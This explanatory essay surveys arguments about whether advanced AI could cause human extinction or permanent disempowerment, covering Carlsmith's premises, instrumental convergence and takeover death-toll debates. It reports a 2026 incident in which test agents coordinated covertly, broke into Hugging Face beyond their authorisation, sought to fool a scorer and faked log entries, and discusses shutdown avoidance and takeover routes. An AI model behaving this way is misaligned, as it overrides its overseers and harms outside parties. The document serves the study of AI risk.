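# Whether Advanced AI Could End Human Survival, and How the Fate of People Alive Now Differs from That of Later Generations

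## What it means for humanity to survive

An existential risk is the risk of an event that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by trapping people in a far worse future than they could have had. Philosophers have treated such risks as a distinct subject since about 2002. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is among the causes they discuss most, because some researchers argue that AI systems could kill everyone, or take control of the world and leave people alive but with no say in it.

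Whether humanity would "survive" such events depends on what the word means. It may mean that the people alive now go on living; that the species *Homo sapiens* continues, whoever its members are; or that humanity keeps its chance of a long and good future. Either of the first two can happen without the other. Everyone who was alive in 1900 has since died, but the species now has several times as many members as it had then. If everyone alive now lived to ninety and nobody had any more children, people would live out their lives but the species would end.

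### Extinction and global catastrophe

*Human extinction* is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, with none to follow. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a surviving group that could no longer have children would not yet be extinct. Whether such a group died out would depend on biology and on what medicine it still had. The paper also distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation. People live across the globe and rely on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a prediction of extinction has to include some account of what kills the survivors.

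*Global catastrophe* is a looser term, for an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. It has no agreed threshold. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to distinguish the worst cases by classifying risks according to their scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk (one person, a local population or all of humankind). Intensity is how badly each member is harmed, and is either "endurable", meaning that people can recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal", meaning that the harm kills or permanently cripples them. Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is a global, endurable risk. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

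Bostrom's scheme classes some terrible events as endurable, including a world war fought with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, still calls the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since mass suffering on a planetary scale can fall below it. That is a fair complaint about which disasters get attention and money, but it is weaker as an objection to the definition, which marks a real difference between losses that people can eventually recover from and losses that they cannot.

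### Existential catastrophe

The worry is much older than its name. Around 1800, naturalists studying fossils were becoming convinced that species can die out, and novelists soon imagined the last man alive, as Mary Shelley did in 1826. After 1945, nuclear weapons made human extinction a practical concern, and in the early 1980s research on nuclear winter described a specific way a war might cause it. In 1996, the philosopher John Leslie published a book giving the subject a full academic treatment.

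Bostrom's 2002 paper grouped nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroids and badly programmed machines together as existential risks, and a field of study grew up around the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, operated at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Cambridge founded its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Some of the field's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources.

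In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised this to a risk that intelligent life from Earth will suffer a "premature" extinction, or will drastically and permanently lose its potential for "desirable" development.

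The 2013 definition adds "premature" because every civilisation ends eventually. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, would end even the most successful species, but does not count this as a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. The other important addition, "desirable", brings in a value judgement, so a rich and technically brilliant world can count as an existential catastrophe if it realises only a small part of the good it could have contained.

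The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves regards it as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's, since extinction would destroy that potential anyway and need not be mentioned separately. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three kinds of catastrophe: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and an inescapable dystopia whose civilisation is intact but has little or no value. Bostrom classifies catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, his term for something close to the greatest feasible control over nature. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, stall permanently below it, reach it in a badly flawed way, or reach it without such flaws and later lose its prospects.

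"Potential" turns out to be slippery. One natural reading is the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading with an imaginary worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but which has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is then as good as it ever was, so on this reading nothing catastrophic has happened, which is hard to accept. She concludes that potential makes more sense as *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

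E[V] = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

In an invented example, a free future has a value of 100, a future under the dictatorship 1, and extinction 0. If freedom was certain before the dictators took over, the expected value was 100. Afterwards, with a 1% chance of freedom, it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. The takeover removes about 98% of the expected value, although the best case is still worth 100. On this account, an existential catastrophe is an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where immediate and painless extinction counts as a total loss.

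"Risk" here also means probability given what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test the first human-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not yet rule the disaster out.

In this literature, "humanity" includes more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom writes of Earth-originating intelligent life because he holds that the biological species is not what people have reason to value. Ord extends the word to any new kinds of moral agent that humans may create, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, and the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily count as one if suitable descendants carried on.

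### AI terms and permanent disempowerment

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work. Definitions differ over which tasks to include and how well the AI must do them, so people can disagree about whether a given system is AGI. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work.

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. In an early example that Bostrom gave in 2002, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Solving the problem was supposed to serve human purposes, but the programmers mistakenly made it the machine's supreme aim. The machine need not hate people or even be conscious. An *AI takeover* occurs when AI systems gain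 control of the world against the will of humans, whatever they then do with the humans.

*Permanent disempowerment* is the lasting loss of human influence over the course of civilisation, whether or not people stay alive and well fed. Sienicki and Sienicki define it by two conditions, that humans no longer have meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and that they have no realistic means of regaining it. Using machines to make decisions does not meet this standard by itself, since people delegate decisions all the time and can usually change the rules or take the work back.

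Humanity could be disempowered within days by a takeover, or gradually and with everyone's consent. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems do the job better. Each transfer might be sensible on its own, but eventually officials could still be signing the orders when nobody is able to change the systems' goals. It would be hard to tell when the loss had become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about collapsed civilisations, whose failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

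They treat disempowerment as existential only where the loss is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and they admit that this involves judging which forms of influence matter. They then define the existential outcome as the occurrence of at least one of three events:

E = extinction ∪ irreversible collapse ∪ permanent disempowerment

The three events overlap, since extinction also ends human influence and a collapsed civilisation might also have lost control of its machines. Simply adding their probabilities would therefore count some outcomes more than once. The probability of E is at least that of the most likely event and at most the sum of all three. A forecaster can therefore consistently give a much higher probability for "existential catastrophe" in this sense than for extinction.

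### Five outcomes

The table applies the three meanings of survival to five possible futures.

| Outcome | People alive now | The species | Humanity's long-term prospects | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and nothing takes humanity's place | Die early | Ends | Lost | Human extinction; existential catastrophe |
| Most people die and the rest rebuild | A minority live on | Continues | Survive, if the rebuilding succeeds | Global catastrophe |
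| Everyone lives out a comfortable life, but humans never again steer events | Live a normal lifespan | Continues | Lost, or much reduced | Permanent disempowerment; existential catastrophe if the loss of potential is drastic |
| Everyone now alive dies of age while generations continue (the present course) | Live a normal lifespan | Continues | Survive | No special name |
| AI systems succeed humans | Depends on how the succession happens | Ends | In dispute | Human extinction; existential catastrophe on some views only |

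People alive now would live out their lives and die both in the comfortable world without human control and on the present course. Nobody thinks of this as a failure of humanity to survive when it happens on the present course. None of the five outcomes has people alive now living past a normal lifespan, which would take medicine that does not yet exist.

Succession by AI systems is the least settled case. It might follow a massacre, or generations of falling birth rates in which nobody dies prematurely and the last humans leave the world to machines. The human species ends either way, but writers disagree about whether AI successors would count as a continuation of humanity.

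### Whose good counts

Which column of the table matters most depends on a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. A couple who decide against having a child do not make things worse for that child, because there is no child. The narrow form of the view counts only people alive at the time of the decision. It gives no independent weight to the possible lives of later generations, people not yet conceived, whose existence depends on present choices.

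On an *impersonal view*, the good in possible future lives counts even if their absence wrongs nobody. Bostrom adopts a simple version as his working assumption: for a life of given quality and length, it makes no difference to its value when it takes place, or whether the person exists already or has yet to come into being. The best-known theory of this type is the total view, which Greaves describes as ranking outcomes by the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. If wᵢ stands for the welfare in the whole life of person i, the value of an outcome is

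V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where n includes the dead, the living and everyone still to come.

The definitions of existential risk do not settle the choice between these views. Bostrom says it is not true by definition that existential catastrophes are bad, and Greaves finds it unclear what a person-affecting approach implies about extinction. The views can give very different answers about a world in which everyone alive now lives to ninety and nobody has any more children. On the narrow person-affecting view, this world is worse than the present course only to the extent that it is worse for people alive now, who might grieve at having no descendants or grow old with nobody to look after them. On the total view, the loss also includes the welfare of every later life that would have been worth living.

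## The argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction

The best-known argument that AI could cause one of these catastrophes is that AI systems with goals nobody intended might try to gain control over people, because control would help them reach those goals, and might succeed. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided this argument into six premises so that readers can see which ones they doubt. The conclusion is that humanity permanently loses power, though extinction would take a further step.

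### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the following claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the uses of power.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look worth using.
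4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause severe harm (he suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage).
5. This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The first premise requires AI systems with three properties. They must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They must make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. Their model of the world must be accurate enough to include what they would gain from having power over people.

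Each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold, so the probability of the conclusion is a product:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Doubt about any one premise therefore lowers the total, though only for this particular route to catastrophe.

Carlsmith's case for the first premise starts from the limits of the brain, which has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can run about ten million times faster. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and people can copy its software. He infers that machines could be much better than people at learning and planning, but this does not establish when anyone will build them. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that nobody will. Other critics dispute that AI systems will soon improve themselves at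 an accelerating rate, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on that.

The second premise is easier to defend. An assistant that can plan and carry out a week's work is worth more than one that only answers questions, and planning may also emerge unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated. Companies already build agents, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once in a set of experiments in July 2026. This may not have been necessary to get most of the benefits of AI. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that many narrow AI services could provide them without a general agent that pursues its own goals.

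### Why aligned systems might be harder to build

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, rather than writing its goals into it by hand, and what they measure may differ from what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head, which hid the dry plants from view. Even a sensible reward can produce the wrong goal. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also came to pursue the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

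Developers might not notice such a mistake in a more capable system. They cannot yet reliably read a system's goals from its inner workings, and a system with goals they would reject has a reason to hide them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, adds the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. Such a system could behave well during testing and stop once it was in real use.

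The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but doubts that it will be severe enough for Carlsmith's argument, which needs systems that care so little about disempowering humanity, or so much about some other goal, that they would disempower humanity to achieve that goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but threatens no one. He also points out that the bucket and keys examples involve very simple systems. A language model has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge and is much better at telling what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours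 to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

The refusal shows that the model can identify the right answer, which the tomato-watering agent could not do. It is weak evidence about what a system would do, since people also give good answers to hypothetical questions and then behave differently under pressure, and a system hiding bad goals would also have refused.

### Instrumental convergence

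The case for the fourth premise rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same things useful. Suppose one AI agent's task is to prove theorems and another's is to run a chain of bakeries. Both would do better with more computers and more money, and neither can continue its task if someone switches it off. Both therefore have a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave them a desire for wealth or survival.

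Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, does not expect AI to have any drive to preserve itself. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals got their survival instinct from evolution, which machines did not go through. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine comes to resent its makers, but it does not apply to the bakery agent, which has to stay switched on to sell bread.

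Thorstad's objection is harder to answer. He distinguishes three claims that often go under the same name:

- Some things, such as money, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would in fact pursue those things.
- A wide range of agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

When Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012, he treated the second claim as following from the first, but Thorstad denies that it does. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third claim is even stronger. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants permanent control of the world.

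Carlsmith can reply that his argument needs only a weaker claim, because his fourth premise is about only some of the systems in use and his fifth is about their combined effect. Even if most AI systems were as scrupulous as Thorstad, a few powerful ones could still cause a disaster. But people could use the scrupulous systems to help stop the rest, which would make the fifth premise harder to establish.

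Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The leading result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The agent's power in a state s is, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to care about:

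Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V* is the total reward from following the best possible plan. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and E stands for the average. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent already has, leaving only what it can still bring about. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

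Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown is a state with only one option, staying off. In a simplified example, an agent can end up in one of three states, "off", A or B, with the rewards 1, 2 and 3 assigned to them in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that picks the state with the highest reward avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 99 alternatives to being off, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the orders.

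Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, in which a huge network of harmless states replaces the single "off" state. An agent that enters Dreamland counts sheep and can never leave. There are more states inside Dreamland than outside it, so by the same counting most agents would choose to go in. If that is right, the danger has an easy solution. If it is absurd, because any intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

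Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's rewards gives us little evidence about the rewards it is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he nearly became one, because his values came from his upbringing, not from chance. An AI system's values likewise come from its training. Resisting shutdown is also much less extreme than setting out to disempower humanity. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, argues that disempowering people might even reduce an AI system's options, by leaving it with fewer agents to deal with.

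These objections undermine the theorem as a proof that real systems will be dangerous, but they do not show that those systems will be safe. Whether they are safe depends on what goals training produces, which nobody can determine by counting states.

### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a much stronger claim than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's, every human will die.

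Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how AI systems are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well, without understanding what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce goals that are related to the intended ones but differ from them in strange ways. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, but they now satisfy it with sweeteners that supply none. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would have little use for humans. It might kill people to stop them interfering, or take the energy and materials they need to live. Developers could learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, but they would have no chance to correct a mistake with the first system strong enough to overpower humanity.

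Carlsmith treats each step as uncertain and asks how likely it is. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects this certainty in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks people who hold it mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience, neat predictions about AI behaviour from first principles often turn out wrong, and people who do not build such systems underestimate how often. He adds that existing models are more psychologically complicated than the single-minded agents in the argument.

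Yudkowsky and Soares answer this sort of doubt by arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. People know this from watching ice melt countless times, but nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so the comparison is only as good as the theory behind it. Amodei's objection is therefore a good reason not to be certain of doom, but it doesn't justify confidence in safety, because if the behaviour of these systems is hard to predict, good behaviour is hard to predict too. Amodei himself regards misalignment as a real risk.

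### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail what they did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took no payment from OpenAI for the work but accepted free use of an OpenAI model for the analysis.

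The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each had to retrieve a piece of data from a target program by exploiting a particular weakness, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, and they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was running no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

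The incident bears on several of Carlsmith's premises. It is good evidence that AI agents can now work together toward a goal for several days. One agent coordinated projects involving hundreds of others, and METR believes that the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. But the incident does not show that these systems outperform the best humans at the tasks that bring power, and their planning was often poor. For example, some agents tried to use nonexistent patterns to predict when their computers would restart.

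The incident also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answer. The agents repeatedly noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Some expressed ethical hesitation, but this very rarely changed what they did. Knowing that an action was wrong was evidently not enough to prevent it. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would do more harm in other circumstances, so Thorstad's point about the *degree* of misalignment stands.

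The best evidence for instrumental convergence comes from METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. METR found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, which would be useful for many purposes, but it did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs and make them fail their tasks, because the results would help the rest. Neither a survival instinct nor the simple model in which each agent pursues only its own task would explain this. The agents seem to have acquired a willingness to help one another that nobody had asked for.

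The incident is much weaker evidence for the fifth premise. Most of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after that, but METR's investigation did not cover this period.

The agents developed a way to make the record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts that METR studied contained faked entries, and all the faked entries it found were small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. However, the same methods could mislead a human reader, and the investigators had so much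 material that they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse most of it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes the investigators as admitting that they could not rule out that this model had misled them.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping from their test environments to cheat. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with the AI company itself. This is an informed impression, and no one has a way to measure how close the incident came. The incidents support the claim that current training sometimes produces agents that knowingly break rules and gather resources in pursuit of a goal, but none is an example of agents seeking control over humanity.

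### From seeking power to disempowering humanity

Carlsmith's fifth premise requires that people fail to stop the systems that seek power. He compares the problem with a nuclear accident, in which contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it. A capable agent with conflicting goals would try to defeat efforts to stop it, and might be more intelligent than the people making them.

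A common argument for this premise is that humans control what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can influence the design of AI systems and decide what to let them do.

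Much therefore depends on whether people's ability to control AI keeps up with what AI can do. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the capabilities of AI systems that could have serious consequences at time t. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens. But there is no agreed way to measure either, and a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may have had a margin to spare. A gap that has stopped growing may also already be dangerous. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that more capable AI is not in itself a catastrophe.

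Disempowerment might also fall short of a catastrophe. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several senses of the word and argues that humanity could be disempowered in many of them without losing its long-term prospects. Others would accept that humans might disappear and still reject the sixth premise, because they hold a person-affecting view or think that AI successors could be wiser than humans. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and does not claim that humans ought to keep power forever.

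### Why extinction needs more than a disaster

Even an AI system trying to kill everyone would have to deal with scattered survivors, many of whom would adapt to the disaster or hide. Killing 99.99% of the more than eight billion people alive would leave over 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the American research organisation RAND, examined this problem. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they considered nuclear war, disease and climate change.

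They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But the team could not exclude engineered pandemics, where the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves, or the deliberate release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer stresses that none of these scenarios could happen by accident and that all would be immensely difficult to carry out.

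The team found that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing long enough to succeed, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

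These findings count against the assumption that a sufficiently clever machine could easily kill everyone. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, for two reasons. First, RAND's team could only assess threats that people already know about, and a superintelligence might discover others. Second, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could cause extinction without aiming for it, because people could die as a side effect of something else the system was doing, just as building a road destroys an anthill.

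Sienicki and Sienicki's paper, which appeared in October 2026, offers a more general way to test such stories. They break each one into steps and ask what might block it at every point. For a catastrophe that spreads from an initial failure, the sequence is roughly:

hazardous AI activity → serious effects in the world → spread on a large scale → failure to intervene → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failure to preserve or recover what people need → existential outcome

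Some steps may happen together, and some scenarios begin partway through the sequence. The initial hazard might be a misaligned system, but it might equally be a system that does exactly what a malicious person asks, or a company that cuts corners to stay ahead of its competitors. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each arrow needs its own evidence, and they give no probability for the whole sequence. The July break-in, for example, is evidence of the first arrow and perhaps of part of the second, but Hugging Face intervened successfully.

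This approach is useful for exposing gaps in an argument, but the barriers may not be independent. If AI systems had already taken control of the world's industry and armed forces, nobody could intervene or rebuild. Living in scattered places protects people well against a single disaster, but would protect them much less against something that could spend decades looking for them or gradually make the planet uninhabitable for them. After a takeover, human survival could depend mainly on the AI systems' goals for the people who were left.

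## Whether people alive now would survive an AI takeover

An AI takeover might not kill anyone, so researchers who worry about one have to estimate its death toll separately from its likelihood. Their guesses for the share of living people who would die range from about half to nearly everyone. These are personal judgements, since nobody has observed a takeover and there is no accepted way to calculate how many people it would kill.

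### Three ways a takeover could kill people

AI systems that had gained power might kill people to keep it. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares points out that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Killing everyone might be easier than watching everyone indefinitely. A system only slightly more capable than humanity would have more reason to kill everyone than a far stronger one would, since people would still have some chance of stopping it.

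People might also die as a side effect of industrial growth. AI systems in full control might build factories, power stations and computers far faster than any human economy has, and the heat and pollution could make the planet uninhabitable. Later they might use the Earth as raw material, or surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze.

Finally, people could die in the struggle for control. Weak AI systems might make threats and carry them out, and several takeover attempts might fail before one succeeded. Rival AI systems might also fight one another. In a comment under Soares's essay, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would add almost nothing to the total resources AI systems could eventually have, but it could decide which of them got those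 resources. Any rival that slowed down to spare the people in its way would therefore risk losing them to another.

Ryan Greenblatt adds a less likely cause in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Because humans feature heavily in AI training, a system might develop preferences about people that lead it to kill them or change them beyond recognition.

Greenblatt doubts that a takeover would have to be bloody. Human coups often kill few people, and avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. An AI system gaining power gradually might avoid a massacre because it could provoke a stronger response, and the system might need human allies for a time. Readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and other countries to trade with, whereas an AI system might need neither. This difference matters most late in a takeover, once machines can do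 people's work. Until then, an AI system would harm itself by killing the people who run the power stations it depends on.

### What it would cost to let people live

Before Soares wrote his essay, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had questioned the case for catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Most of the gaps she lists in that case are reasons to doubt that a takeover would happen at all, but one bears on whether AI systems would have any reason to kill everyone. Grace says that ruling the universe might help her a little in finding a good romance, but would take an absurd amount of effort for that purpose. Similarly, an AI system trying to increase Amazon's market share might never find that murdering all humans was its best plan. She accepts that taking over would be easier for an AI system than for her, but says nobody has shown that it would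 be easy enough to be worthwhile.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argued that existing work already addresses her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. In any case, the difficulty of taking over would protect people less after a takeover, because the system would already have overcome most of it.

Grace (2023) then considered whether powerful AI systems might trade with people. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. Grace thinks this is because people can't talk to ants, not because ants have nothing to offer. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day if someone could explain the job to them. AI systems can talk to people, and even a person with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way.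 But Grace admits that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans can eventually.

Soares wrote his essay partly in response. He argues that an AI system able to rearrange matter well enough could turn a human trading partner into a better one, or into a machine it would not have to pay. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and horses that are no longer useful survive because some people like them. A system completely indifferent to people would have no such reason to keep them. It could also burn living things for energy even if the Sun supplied far more, because it could use both.

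Christiano replied that Soares should have asked how much an AI system would gain by killing humans. He guesses that killing them would increase the resources the system could eventually use by between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing them would reduce those resources mainly through a delay, probably closer to a month than a year, while the system kept the Earth habitable. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that sets out later can reach slightly fewer of them. If, as a simplification, everything now within reach slipped away at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose one part in 120 billion.

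Keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for human survival could lead an AI system to do it. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and says that most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, and finds it hard to be confident that they would not care at all about the civilisation that made them. However, a system that slightly disliked having humans around could get rid of them just as easily. Christiano thinks it is about 50% likely, rather than 99%, that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

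Soares answered that he had only meant to explain why an *indifferent* AI system would kill people. He believes that making a system care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also acknowledged that he had not thought much about what might happen to any survivors. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how likely a system is to be indifferent, and less about what an indifferent system would do.

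AI systems might also keep people alive because others could reward them for it. For example, they might spread through space and meet aliens who value humans. Greenblatt also takes seriously the possibility of *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each act as the other would wish because each can predict what the other will do. Nobody has observed a trading partner of either kind, yet when a reader asked why he thought AI systems would be willing to spare people, Greenblatt attributed about 60% of his view to trade of one kind or another and 40% to the systems' own preferences, though he wasn't sure of the split.

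### Why slight care might not be enough

Yudkowsky rejects the argument that a superintelligence would spare humanity because doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

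The example shows that having the resources to do something is not a reason to do it. It does not address Christiano's argument that AI systems might have some reason of their own, however weak, to spare people.

A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a stronger objection, which is that an AI system that cared slightly about people might still give up nothing to save them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a delay that loses a billionth of the reachable universe might still lose a whole galaxy, and the AI might always find something it would rather do with that galaxy.

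Greenblatt replied that by "slight care" he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. Even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. But this is evidence about people, and other readers doubted that AI systems, whose training is very different from human upbringing, would have the same kind of preference.

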